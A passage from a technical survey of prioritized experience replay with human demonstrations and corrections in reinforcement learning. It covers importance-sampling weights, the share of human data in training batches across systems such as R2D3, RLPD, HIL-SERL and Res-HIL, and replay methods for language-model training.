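When the agent samples flagged accidents at the blind corner five times as often, the learned value is about −1.75 at $\beta = 0.6$ and −1, the correct value, at $\beta = 1$. But the weights at $\beta = 1$ also reduce the human data's influence on learning to its share of the buffer. A single $\beta$ for the whole buffer therefore can't both correct the inflated accident probability and keep the extra emphasis on human data.

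In the earlier Montezuma's Revenge example, DQfD's priority bonus gave human demonstrations 22% of the samples if all the TD errors were zero. After importance weighting at $\beta = 0.6$, DQfD's starting value, those demonstrations have about 5% of the total influence. At $\beta = 1$ they have 1.8%, the same as with no bonus. Annealing $\beta$ therefore also phases out the emphasis on human data, whether or not the agent still needs it.

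Hester and colleagues' sampling curves show that on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall the agent drew demonstrations more and more often as training went on, but $\beta$ was rising over the same period, so each draw received a smaller weight. The demonstrations' influence may therefore have grown much less than their sampling frequency, or even shrunk. The weights apply to the whole update. If that includes the imitation loss, frequent replay doesn't strengthen imitation by the end of training either.

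### What extra sampling still changes

Full correction keeps the average update the same as under uniform sampling but changes how much individual updates vary around it. For example, a batch of 256 might be drawn from a buffer of a million transitions, with half the batch reserved for the 2,000 human ones. Before normalisation, each human transition has a weight of 0.004 and each agent transition has a weight of about 2. The 128 human transitions have a total weight of 0.512, which is also the average number of human transitions in a uniformly sampled batch, where each has a weight of 1. Most uniformly sampled batches contain no human transitions, though, while every batch from the corrected mixture includes their small weighted contribution.

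Full correction makes the agent's part of the update noisier, because the corrected batch has only 128 agent transitions, each with twice the weight, while a uniform batch has about 255. In this example, the total noise falls only if the updates from human transitions are typically more than 22 times as large as those from the agent's. That seems unlikely for a buffer of competent, uneventful demonstrations. For most human data, full correction therefore uses half the computation on transitions that have little effect on the update.

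Prioritizing by TD error can reduce gradient variance even after full correction. If the agent samples in exact proportion to the error, it draws a transition with an error of 5 fifty times as often as one with an error of 0.1. Full correction then gives the first transition a fiftieth of the weight, so all weighted errors are the same size. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, for a given average, equal steps minimise the variance of the gradient with respect to the value estimate. This may partly explain why fully corrected prioritization still beat uniform replay on average in the Atari comparison. Human flags bring the same benefit only to the extent that the flagged transitions happen to have large errors.

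Schaul and colleagues point out another advantage of importance sampling that does apply to human data. A neural network's gradient is reliable only for small changes to the weights. If a transition is replayed five times as often, full correction makes each step a fifth of the size. Because each step is computed from the updated network, the five small steps follow a curved loss better than one large step. In their Atari comparison, the uncorrected version needed a quarter of the learning rate used for uniform replay, while the fully corrected version could use the full rate.

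An early version of the prioritized replay agent used a simpler method to remove the bias. It had no importance-sampling weights and instead lowered the priority exponent $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0 during training, so that sampling gradually became uniform. For human-flagged data, this would end with the same average update as annealing $\beta$, without filling later batches with transitions whose weights are close to zero.

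### The buffer is not the world

The weights restore the distribution of the buffer, which may not match the true odds if the stored passes round the corner include a run of bad luck. The buffer also doesn't match the agent's current behaviour. Schaul and colleagues observe that uniform sampling favours out-of-date transitions, from policies that have typically been updated hundreds of thousands of times since. Full correction brings that bias back. It also doesn't correct for keeping some transitions permanently. Suppose an agent has collected 50 million transitions, and the buffer keeps the latest million along with 2,000 demonstrations. The demonstrations are 0.004% of all the experience but 0.2% of the buffer, and full correction restores the 0.2% share.

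Even a representative buffer doesn't guarantee the right value, because the learned value also depends on the loss. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, deep Q-learning agents traditionally use the Huber loss, which limits the effect of any TD error larger than 1. Under this loss, an accident worth −10 lowers the estimate no more than one worth −2 would. If accidents happen on 10% of passes and the sampling is perfectly corrected, the learned value of cutting the corner settles at about −0.11, a ninth of the true value of −1. In this case, uncorrected oversampling of accidents would partly offset the error, but only by coincidence.

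### Returns that run through a person's actions

When DQfD computes a ten-step target from a demonstration, the person chose all ten moves, so the target estimates the value of the first move if the person makes the next nine and the agent then takes over. A one-step target avoids this dependence on the person's later moves because it uses the agent's own estimate right after the first move.

Suppose that after a person shifts the plug to the right, it still needs a delicate push, which the person always gets right and the agent gets right half the time. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, a two-step target that includes the person's push is 1, but the shift is worth only 0.5 under the agent's current policy. Importance-sampling weights can't correct this error because they change how strongly the transition affects the estimate but leave the target at 1.

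A target of 1 is an overestimate if the critic is evaluating the current policy. It can be correct in Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best possible policy, because the operator has shown that success is achievable. A clumsy operator is a problem in both cases. If the operator succeeds only 20% of the time, the average target is 0.2, and the critic undervalues a perfectly good shift.

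The correction for this uses a different ratio, which compares two policies instead of two ways of sampling:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent would take action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the probability that whoever was in control would take it. For a multi-step return, the agent multiplies the ratios $\pi(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$ for all the actions after the first. This gives more weight to returns the agent would likely have produced itself and less to the others.

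Importance sampling can have high variance. Say the agent always takes the action it values most, and the person picks the same one 80% of the time. The ratio for an action is 1.25 when they agree and 0 when they don't. A ten-step return includes nine actions after the first, and the person agrees with the agent on all nine only about 13% of the time, so the other 87% of returns get a weight of zero and the rest get a weight of about 7.5. The average is right, but it depends on a small fraction of the data. Schaul and colleagues describe this high variance as a problem when the two policies differ substantially, and people usually take over because they disagree with the agent.

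The sampler computes $P(i)$ exactly, but nobody knows $\mu$, the probability that a person would move a joystick in a particular way. A designer would have to estimate it from the recordings, which may amount to a few minutes of data.

Schaul and colleagues suggest that the ratio $\rho$ could also go into the priority, for example as $\rho \cdot |\delta|$. That makes sense for finding old transitions that still resemble the agent's behaviour, but it would be self-defeating for human corrections, because $\rho$ is close to zero when the agent would almost never have made the person's move. The agent would therefore hardly ever replay the corrections that taught it something new.

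DQfD's ten-step formula contains no policy ratio. When Hester and colleagues removed the ten-step loss on two games, early scores dropped sharply, so the benefit of spreading reward faster evidently outweighed the bias from omitting the ratio in those games. The same may not be true of takeovers by tired or unskilled operators. A designer could end each return at the first move where the person and the agent differ, but many returns from takeovers would then be only one step long.

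### Do the weights work in deep networks?

The derivation of $k^{1-\beta}$ describes the average update, but the trained network may not reflect the weights to the same degree. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on image and text classifiers. In the main experiment, they trained a network to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had vanished for most of the weight ratios they tried.

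By then, networks trained with different weights agreed about as much as networks that differed only in their random starting point. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of the models that differed only in starting point. The first figure is somewhat inflated because each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine networks.

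The likely explanation is that a large network can classify every training image correctly, so it doesn't have to trade errors on one class against errors on the other. Earlier theory had shown that a linear classifier, trained for long enough on data that a straight line can separate, converges to the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends only on where the points are, so weighting or repeating an example doesn't move it. On such data, the bias from oversampling would fade with long training, as would the effect of the weights meant to correct it.

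Later work supports the finding. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains formally how the fading arises from the way gradient descent selects among solutions. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found a strong early effect that wore off. Byrd and Lipton restored part of the effect by penalising large network weights (the L2 penalty that DQfD also uses) or with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't help. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the size of the restored effect depends on settings unrelated to the importance weights.

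All of these experiments concern classification, but in value learning the same input can have different targets. If the robot's records of the blind corner were identical, no network could output both −10 and 0 for them. It would have to output a single value in between, and the importance weights would determine that value however long training lasted. The theory would therefore hold in the case where oversampling does the most damage.

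With real camera images, though, a large enough network could memorise which ones preceded an accident and fit all of them, whatever their weights. Its estimate for a new view of the corner would then depend on which stored images that view resembled. Ordinary replay probably causes much less memorisation, because new transitions keep arriving and the targets keep changing. Memorisation is most likely with a small, permanent set of human transitions that the agent replays thousands of times. An experiment that varied $\beta$ and tracked a critic's estimates for flagged and unflagged states would help to settle the question.

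### What the algorithms do in practice

Hester and colleagues start $\beta$ at 0.6 and attribute the value to Schaul and colleagues, whose published settings start at 0.4 or 0.5. The choice matters mainly early in training. For a demonstration with no TD error, starting at 0.6 instead of 0.4 lowers the initial net emphasis from 5.2 to 3.0.

The account of PHIL-TD3 is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues describe an optional correction with a weight of $p^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ falls to zero during training, the reverse of the usual schedule. They describe the end point as fully uniform sampling, but in their formula $\beta = 0$ makes every weight 1, so there is no correction. Their list of settings gives $\beta = 1$, while the critic's loss and the pseudocode include no weight.

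These versions imply quite different algorithms. For example, when a human correction has an advantage of zero and a TD error of 0.1, the agent draws it 4.2 times as often as a comparable step of its own. The correction's net emphasis stays at 4.2 without importance weights and at 1 with $\beta$ fixed at 1. If $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0 during training, the emphasis rises from 1 to 4.2, so human data gains influence, whereas in DQfD it loses influence. Wu and colleagues found that changing the strength of the advantage term changed the final scores, which is easier to explain if the importance-sampling correction was weak or absent. Anyone reimplementing the method should choose a schedule deliberately and report it.

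Good results don't require importance-sampling weights. Fujimoto and colleagues designed a variant of prioritized replay that omits them and adjusts the priorities to suit the loss. It beat the ordinary version in nine of ten Atari games, by 53% on average. Because the variant also changes the priorities, the comparison doesn't show that the weights were harmful.

Some recent robot systems draw a fixed share of each training batch from human data. Full importance-sampling correction would defeat the purpose of that fixed share, because it would reduce the human data's influence to its share of the buffer. The actor losses in two such systems, SiLRI and OHP-RL, contain no sampling weight. It is less clear whether any of these systems corrects the critic's loss, where learning the wrong outcome probabilities would do the damage.

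With separate buffers, the designer can compromise by computing $N$ and $P(i)$ within each buffer. The weights then correct any prioritization among the human transitions and among the agent's own, but leave the ratio between the two groups as the designer set it. This works if the person's decision to step in didn't depend on how things turned out. If the human buffer contains only the passes through the corner that ended in accidents, the weighted human data will still show every pass ending in one.

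## How much of the training data should come from people?

When human data has its own buffer, the designer sets the human share directly, and published settings differ by a factor of 128. R2D3, a 2019 DeepMind agent, did best when about one sample in 256 came from a demonstration. RLPD, a 2023 algorithm that HIL-SERL builds on, takes half of every batch from data collected before training. Both results come from careful experiments, so the right share probably depends on the task and on how much data the agent collects for itself.

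### R2D3: one sample in 256

Each item in an R2D3 batch has a fixed probability, called the demonstration ratio, of coming from the demonstrations. Batches hold 32 items, so at a ratio of 1/256 a demonstration appears about once in eight batches. Each item is a sequence of 80 steps, because the agent has a memory and needs context. The first 40 steps only warm up the memory, and the agent learns from the other 40.

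The DeepMind team built eight tasks in a simulated 3D world for this agent. In nearly all of them, the only positive reward is a large apple at the end, which can take hundreds of actions to reach. In Baseball, the agent has to find a stick, knock an object off a plinth, carry the object to a sensor that opens a door, and walk through to the apple. Colours, shapes and positions change between episodes, so copying a recorded sequence of actions doesn't work. Three people recorded 100 demonstrations per task, and 256 copies of the agent then trained for at least 10 billion steps.

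| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for R2D3 | Best ratio of the four tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | Knock an object off a plinth and use it to open a door | Human level or better | 1/256 |
| Drawbridge | Choose the most rewarding route over drawbridges | Human level or better | Little difference |
| Navigate Cubes | Dig through a wall of blocks | Human level or better | 1/256 |
| Wall Sensor | Touch an object to a sensor | Human level or better | Little difference |
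| Push Blocks | Push the block of the right colour into a recess | Learned, below human level | 1/256 |
| Wall Sensor Stack | Stack two objects to hold a door open | Learned in one run of five | 1/256 |
| Remember Sensor | Fetch a block matching a colour seen earlier | Failed | Not tested |
| Throw Across | Throw one object over a gap and carry another round it | Failed | Not tested |

Without demonstrations, R2D3 learned none of the eight tasks. A version without memory and an agent that only imitated the recordings also learned none. The human share therefore has to be above zero, but it can be small. In a comparison of four ratios on six tasks, with five runs for each combination, lower ratios consistently did better than higher ones, and the best ratio was tiny on four of the tasks. A run counted as successful if the agent reached the apple in at least 75% of its last 25 episodes.

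According to *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, such a small share is enough because the demonstrations mainly steer the agent's exploration. After 5 billion steps of Push Blocks, the agent without demonstrations was still wandering at random, while R2D3 spent its time in the useful part of the room and pushed the blocks much more. R2D3 only began to learn from reward after about 20 billion steps. In Baseball, R2D3 agents that had never reached the apple were already picking up the stick.

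The paper suggests that larger shares may do worse because the agent overfits to the demonstrations. Systematically varying the number of demonstrations would have been a good test of this, but the team didn't do it. In one extra experiment, they added 30 demonstrations of Throw Across, a task at which the human demonstrators had succeeded only 54% of the time. R2D3 went from failing in every run to solving the task in every run.

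### RLPD: half of every batch

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces RLPD, a method designed to work with any kind of earlier data, from a few expert demonstrations to large logs of mediocre behaviour. For each update, RLPD draws 128 transitions from that data and 128 from the agent's own buffer. It uses no imitation loss or pre-training. On 21 simulated tasks it matched or beat the best earlier methods, including by a factor of 2.5 on a task where a robot hand opens a door.

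Ball and colleagues also varied the share of prior data and found that it made little difference. With a share of 25%, the agent finished slightly better on a walking task whose prior data was mediocre, but it learned more slowly and less consistently on tasks with sparse rewards. Filling the batches entirely with prior data did not work. They concluded that half was the best compromise between speed, consistency and final performance. But even 25% is 64 times the share that suited R2D3, so their result is weak evidence about very small shares.

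A second comparison, with uniform sampling, better explains why half works. Many earlier methods put the prior data into the agent's buffer at the start and sample everything uniformly. With only 22 human demonstrations of a robot hand spinning a pen, drawing half of each batch from them clearly improved exploration, because more of the sampled transitions carried a reward. With a large log of mediocre walking, uniform sampling gave the agent a good start but then held it back, because too few samples came from its own recent behaviour. Fixing the share at half gives a small human dataset more influence than uniform sampling would and a large one less, so it is a sensible default when the designer doesn't yet know how useful the data will be.

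The half share also required a change to the critic. When Ball and colleagues added it to a standard actor-critic algorithm, the value estimates on some complex tasks grew without limit. The critic overrated untried actions, and the inflated targets raised its next estimates further.

Their remedy is *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside a network so that their overall size stays fixed. If $\psi(s,a)$ is the normalised signal that enters the critic's last layer, and $w$ is that layer's weights, then

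$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^{\top}\mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\psi(s,a)\rVert \le \lVert w\rVert$$

where relu sets negative numbers to zero and the scale is such that $\lVert\psi\rVert$ is at most 1. The bound is the same for every state and action, including ones far from the data. An unfamiliar action can still get too high a value, but the value can't keep growing just because the action is further from anything the critic has seen.

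Layer normalisation mattered most with human data. Ball and colleagues kept only the 22 expert human recordings out of 500 trajectories for three robot-hand tasks. RLPD still beat the best earlier method when it used layer normalisation, but made no progress on any of the three tasks without it. A small set of competent demonstrations covers few states and few mistakes, so the critic has to extrapolate more.

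### What could reconcile the two results

Part of the difference comes from how often the agent replays each transition. With 2,000 human transitions and 128 human samples per batch, as in the earlier example, the agent replays each human transition about 640 times in 10,000 updates. The table shows how that count changes with the human share of a 256-sample batch.

| Human share | Replays of each human transition in 10,000 updates | Replays of each agent transition, if 100,000 are stored | The same, if 1,000,000 are stored |
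|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 5 | 25.5 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 128 | 23 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 320 | 19.2 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 640 | 12.8 | 1.3 |

With a share of 1/256, each human transition would be replayed less often than under uniform sampling if the agent had stored 100,000 transitions of its own, but about twice as often as each of the agent's transitions if it had stored a million. So a small share can still emphasize human data when the agent has collected a lot of its own. R2D3's demonstrations were a tiny fraction of its 10 billion steps, and a ratio of 1/256 gave them at least several hundred times the influence that their number alone would have given them.

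The number of updates also matters. RLPD makes up to 20 updates for each environment step, so a robot acting ten times a second would make 10,000 updates in 50 seconds if the computer could keep up. The agent may need that rate of repetition when real experience is scarce. Ball and colleagues ran RLPD for at most 300,000 steps on a set of maze tasks, because it had converged by then. Over billions of steps, drawing half of every batch from the same few recordings would replay each one an enormous number of times. R2D3 avoided this. At its best ratio, it replayed a typical sequence from the Baseball demonstrations only once or twice in 10,000 updates.

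R2D3's tasks also favour a small share of human demonstrations because their starting conditions vary so much. One hundred recordings cover few of the possible combinations of colours, shapes and room layouts, so a network that fits them closely may learn details that don't apply to the next episode. A robot that always inserts the same memory card into the same slot faces less variety, even if its arm starts from a different position each time. Demonstrations of that task resemble what the robot will encounter later, so replaying them often is less likely to teach it irrelevant details.

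When rewards are sparse, an agent needs some human data because it won't find the reward alone, but sparsity doesn't determine how much it needs. Ball and colleagues found that lowering the human share to 25% hurt mainly where rewards were sparse, yet R2D3's best share was far lower with rewards at least as sparse. An agent that trains for billions of steps can see a rewarded demonstration rarely and then practise until it succeeds itself, whereas a robot with an hour of training needs demonstrations more often so that the value of success spreads quickly to earlier states.

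The quality of the prior data could push the best share either way. Mediocre data soon becomes less useful than the agent's own experience, which argues for a smaller share, as in the walking task. But a demonstration that contains the only known route to a reward is valuable even if it is clumsy. The two agents also differ in design. RLPD uses ten critics and layer normalisation to make heavy reuse of prior data stable, so a half share that works for RLPD might fail in R2D3. Separating these explanations would require varying both the human share and the amount of agent data, with the same algorithm and demonstrations.

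### Live interventions: HIL-SERL and Res-HIL

Robot systems that learn from live takeovers have mostly adopted RLPD's half. In HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues draw equally from a demonstration buffer and a buffer of online experience. They store each takeover in both, while the robot's own transitions go only into the online buffer. The true human share is therefore above a half. If a fraction $f$ of the online buffer comes from takeovers, it is

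$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{f}{2}$$

Early in training, when a person might control the robot 20% of the time, 60% of the samples come from human control. This share falls towards 50% as the person steps in less often.

Takeovers also reduce the repetition that a half share causes. If corrections expand the demonstration buffer from 2,000 transitions to 10,000, each transition is replayed about 128 times in 10,000 updates instead of 640. The added transitions also come from states where the robot had trouble.

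With these settings, HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on all its tasks, usually within one to two and a half hours of training. The tasks included inserting memory cards and solid-state drives into a motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf, and using two arms to fit a timing belt over two pulleys, which took six hours of training. Policies that imitated a comparable number of demonstrations and corrections succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, and only 2% of the time on the timing belt.

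Luo and colleagues varied the kind of human data they used, but did not publish a comparison of different human shares. Without any demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded on three test tasks. With 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number, and no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time at inserting a memory card and never at assembling a car dashboard. With 20 to 30 demonstrations and live corrections, it reached 100% on both. The third task, flipping an object in a pan, is too fast for a person to correct easily, and the robot reached 100% on it with demonstrations alone. For the two slower tasks, replacing some demonstrations with corrections evidently helped more than collecting more demonstrations.

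They also advise the operator to make specific corrections and let the robot explore in between, rather than take over for long stretches and carry the robot all the way to success. Long takeovers make the critic overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. This problem gets worse as the human share of the data rises, because more of the sampled successes then depend on actions the robot can't yet perform.

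Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Res-HIL* that they use equal shares to keep rare human corrections from being underrepresented in training. Their system first trains a policy to imitate 20 demonstrations, then keeps it fixed. A second network learns a small adjustment, called a residual, that the robot adds to each action of the fixed policy. Each batch of 64 transitions contains 32 from demonstrations and takeovers and 32 from the online buffer, which also holds takeovers, as in HIL-SERL.

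The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. Training lasted 20 minutes on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on the others.

| Task | Fixed imitation policy | HIL-SERL after 10 minutes | Res-HIL after 10 minutes | HIL-SERL, final | Res-HIL, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 36 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Peg in hole, hard | 28 | 30 | 64 | 94 | 96 |
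| Inserting a vent lid | 44 | 10 | 50 | 84 | 100 |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 46 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 88 |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 70 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 100 |

Both systems use equal shares, so the share can't explain the gap between them. Res-HIL begins with a policy that already works some of the time, whereas HIL-SERL has to learn the whole task. The 45 minutes of training is also short compared with the training times in HIL-SERL's own experiments. On the vent lid, HIL-SERL would also have scored 100% rather than 84% if Iavorskaia and colleagues had counted lids that the robot pushed straight through the opening instead of inserting one edge first.

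Res-HIL was tested on the easy peg task with its parts removed one at a time. The full system reached 100% in 8 minutes. It took 16 minutes when the residual no longer started at zero, and it reached only 92% in 30 minutes without the penalty on the steps just before a takeover. Without the imitation loss on human actions, it reached 20%. That last run presumably still drew half of its samples from human data, which suggests that a high share did little for this system unless the actor also copied the person. No other shares were tested.

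Equal sampling has become a convention in this field without much direct evidence for the exact ratio. HIL-SERL is a baseline in several later comparisons, including Luo and colleagues' evaluation of ReF-HIL on five real-robot tasks, and designers who start from HIL-SERL's code inherit its equal sampling. RLPD's ablation suggests that moderate changes to the ratio would do little harm, but it used simulated tasks with a fixed dataset and no new human corrections during training.

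### Shares that adapt during training

A fixed share takes no account of whether the old data is still relevant. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, replaced it with a priority based on how much each transition resembles the agent's current experience. The priority is the ratio

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\text{on}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)}$$

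where $d^{\text{on}}$ is how common the state and action are in the agent's own recent data, and $d^{\text{off}}$ is how common they are in the old data. If a certain move makes up 0.5% of the new data and 0.1% of the old, its ratio is 5. If the percentages are reversed, the ratio is 0.2, and the agent draws the first move 25 times as often as the second. Nobody can count exact matches among continuous movements, so a neural network learns to estimate the ratio from samples of both buffers.

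The method samples all transitions from a single buffer according to their priority, so the share of old data it replays changes automatically. When the old data came from random actions, its share fell quickly as a simulated walking robot improved. When the data included expert behaviour, the agent kept replaying it throughout training. On a walking task that started from random data, the method also outperformed both uniform sampling and using only new data.

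An agent can't always switch abruptly to its own data. Lee and colleagues pre-trained a simulated running robot on a mediocre dataset, then continued training it on new experience alone. Its average score fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000 because the critic was unreliable in the unfamiliar states that the robot now reached. Sampling uniformly from old and new data avoided the drop but slowed later improvement.

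With human-flagged experience, this priority gives little replay to demonstrations of things the agent has never managed to do, because they look unlike its current behaviour and so get a low ratio. Lee and colleagues partly avoid this by pre-training on the old data, after which the agent's behaviour already overlaps with the best parts of it. An agent that starts from scratch has no such overlap, so the ratio would favour the demonstrations it needs least.

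Liu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Aligned Active Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, combine the ratio with an estimate of how good the action was. Their method, A3RL, gives a transition from the old data the priority

$$p(s,a) = w(s,a)\,\exp\left[\xi\left(\hat A(s,a) - \beta\,\hat\sigma(s,a)\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat A$ is the action's advantage over the agent's current policy, averaged over about ten critics, and $\hat\sigma$ is how much those critics disagree. The constants $\xi$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the advantage and the disagreement count. Transitions from the agent's own buffer use the same formula without $w$.

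PHIL-TD3's bonus for human corrections also uses the exponential of an advantage. A3RL adds an adjustable scale, $\xi$, so a designer can compensate for a change in the units of reward, and it discounts estimates that the critics disagree on. With $\xi$ and $\beta$ both set to 1, an advantage of 2 with a disagreement of 0.5 multiplies the priority by 4.5, while the same advantage with a disagreement of 2 leaves it unchanged. This discount protects the agent from noisy estimates, but it may also lower the priority of human corrections, because they are often unfamiliar actions and critics will probably disagree most about those.

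A3RL still draws half of each batch from each buffer, so the human share doesn't change, and it uses the priorities only to choose samples within each buffer. This limits the damage if the critics misjudge the old data, because half of each batch comes from that data however low its priorities fall. Liu and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier methods on standard simulated tasks, with larger gains on the harder robot-hand tasks.

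*Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simpler method that needs no extra network. The method scores each recorded trajectory by how closely its actions match what the current policy would do, and weights all the transitions in it accordingly. Like balanced replay, it can give too little weight to human corrections, because a trajectory full of actions the agent wouldn't take gets a low score. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum share for human-flagged data and using the scores to allocate the rest.

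### Discarding the old data

The human share can also fall to zero after pre-training. Agents' performance usually collapses when that happens. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) investigated why and found a way to prevent it.

In one experiment, an agent that had learned from a fixed dataset of simulated kitchen tasks continued training with 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% of each batch drawn from that dataset. The less old data each batch contained, the more the agent's performance dropped. In every case, its TD errors stayed small on the new data but grew on the old data, so monitoring only the new data would not reveal that the agent was forgetting.

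Zhou and colleagues trace the collapse to how such agents learn from fixed datasets. Their training deliberately gives low values to actions outside the data so that the agent doesn't overrate them. When the agent starts to act for itself, it reaches new states where those low values enter the critic's targets. This lowers the values of earlier steps, and the policy gets worse before the critic recovers. Both this underestimation and the runaway overestimation in RLPD come from the values the critic gives to actions for which it has no data.

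Their method, WSRL, lets the pre-trained policy act unchanged for 5,000 steps before any further training. Those steps fill the new buffer with experience that resembles both the old data and what the agent will do next. The agent then learns with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm that has ten critics and layer normalisation, without using the old dataset. In simulation, it learned at least as fast as methods that kept the old data, and usually reached better final performance. Starting the buffer with 5,000 transitions from the old dataset worked less well than letting the policy collect new ones.

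On a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame, the pre-trained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. WSRL raised this to 20 of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes for the initial steps. SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, had the same dataset in its buffer but failed all 20 trials after 50 minutes. The arm often drifted into positions the data didn't cover and stopped there.

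This is a serious challenge to permanent retention, but the data in the robot experiment came from an earlier training run, not from people. Its roughly 17,000 transitions included many failures, so they covered much more than a few clean demonstrations would. In the simulated tasks, keeping the pre-trained critic helped most when the data covered many situations. It made little difference on the robot-hand and kitchen tasks, where coverage was narrower and most of the benefit came from the pre-trained policy. An agent with only 20 human recordings might therefore retain what it learned about how to act, but little knowledge of what to avoid.

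Live corrections are harder to discard, because they keep arriving after pre-training has ended. Under WSRL they would enter the new buffer as ordinary experience and lose influence as the robot collected more. As a test, a designer could run HIL-SERL with the demonstrations removed after a warm-up and the corrections kept in their own buffer. If performance didn't drop, that would suggest the demonstrations were needed only early in training, and the whole human share of the data could go to corrections.

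### Language models

Language models usually learn from much fresher data than robots do. In a typical setup, the model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Training then discards the answers or reuses them only briefly. People influence this process through the scoring and through earlier training on human-written text, but these batches normally contain no human-written answers.

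When training reuses stored answers, the age-based priority decay that Ma and colleagues added keeps stale answers from dominating. If the decay halves an answer's priority every 100 updates, the priority falls to about a thousandth of its original value after 1,000 updates. Solutions written by people, like recorded demonstrations, would need to be exempt from the decay because no earlier version of the model produced them.

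Human or expert solutions are difficult to use because the model might almost never have written them. If it gives each word of a 100-word solution a typical probability of 0.8, the whole solution has a probability of about two in ten billion. A correction that multiplied the policy ratios over the whole solution would be useless, for the same reason as with long robot returns.

LUFFY, a 2025 method for training models to reason, adds solutions from a stronger model to the groups of answers that the learner writes itself. It reshapes the weight on each word so that improbable words still influence the update. The benefit is clearest on questions the learner can't solve. If all seven of the learner's answers fail and score 0, they give no signal, because none is better than the rest. Adding one correct expert solution with a score of 1 raises the average to 0.125, so the expert solution is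 0.875 above average and each failed answer is 0.125 below. As the learner starts to solve the question itself, the average rises and the expert solution's advantage shrinks toward zero, even though its share of the group stays the same.

ExGRPO, also from 2025, replays correct answers that the model wrote earlier. It favours questions of medium difficulty and answers the model is relatively certain about. This is closer to prioritized replay, but the priority comes from the model's own success rate and confidence.

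None of these three methods gives priority to answers that a person wrote, corrected or flagged. LUFFY's expert answers come from other models, ExGRPO replays the learner's own answers, and Ma and colleagues adjust priorities for age. No published language-model method seems to give human-flagged answers a priority bonus like the one DQfD gives demonstrations.

Prioritized replay would have to treat flagged mistakes and corrected solutions differently. If a reviewer flags a mistake that the model made 5,000 updates ago, the current model may no longer make it, and replaying it would waste computation. The designer could therefore let the priority of flagged mistakes decay unless the current model still gives them a high probability. A correct solution stays correct, so it could keep its priority until the model can reliably produce an equally good answer.

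## Is sampling more often the same as changing the loss?

Sampling some transitions more often is the same as changing the loss for the average update. Fujimoto and colleagues proved in 2020 that training on prioritized samples moves the value estimates in the same average direction as training on uniform samples with a different loss. Replaying human-flagged transitions more often therefore changes the effective loss, even if the loss code stays the same. Over a whole training run, however, the two approaches can produce quite different agents.

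### The proof

Let $g_i$ be the gradient from transition $i$, which gives the direction and size of the change it would make. Let $u_i$ be its priority after applying the exponent, and $\bar u$ the mean of these priorities over the $N$ transitions in the buffer. The agent draws transition $i$ with probability $u_i / \sum_j u_j$, so the average gradient is

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\, g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{u_i}{\bar u}\, g_i$$

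The two sides are equal because the priorities add up to $N\bar u$. The right-hand side is the average gradient under uniform sampling, with each gradient multiplied by its priority divided by the mean priority. Conversely, a designer can replace positive loss weights with sampling probabilities.

Suppose a person has flagged 50 of the 1,000 transitions in a buffer, and flagged transitions have priority 5 while the others have priority 1. The priorities add up to 1,200. Flagged transitions account for 250 of that, so they make up 20.8% of the samples instead of 5%. The mean priority is 1.2. Uniform sampling gives the same average gradient if the loss is weighted by 5/1.2 = 4.17 on flagged transitions and 1/1.2 = 0.83 on the rest.

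The weight has to be treated as a constant when computing gradients. This matters for priorities that depend on the network, such as PHIL-TD3's bonus, which grows with the critic's value for the human action. If gradients flowed through that bonus in the loss, training could reduce the loss by lowering the critic's value for the human action.

### When extra weight changes what the agent learns

A different weight doesn't always lead to a different result. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof extend the equivalence to partly corrected sampling. With fixed priorities and importance-sampling weights of strength $\beta$, the agent minimises a loss proportional to

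$$\sum_i u_i^{1-\beta}\, \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on transition $i$. In a table of values, as the blind-corner example showed, the total weight on a state and action affects only how fast the agent learns its value, while the division of that weight among the recorded outcomes can change the value itself.

In one experiment, a safe route gives a reward of 1, and a risky route gives 80 once in a hundred tries, for an average of 0.8. Averaged over training, ordinary prioritized replay reached a goal in 19% of evaluations. SAMPLE, which keeps the priority of each state-action pair but draws the pair's outcomes evenly, reached a goal in 68%.

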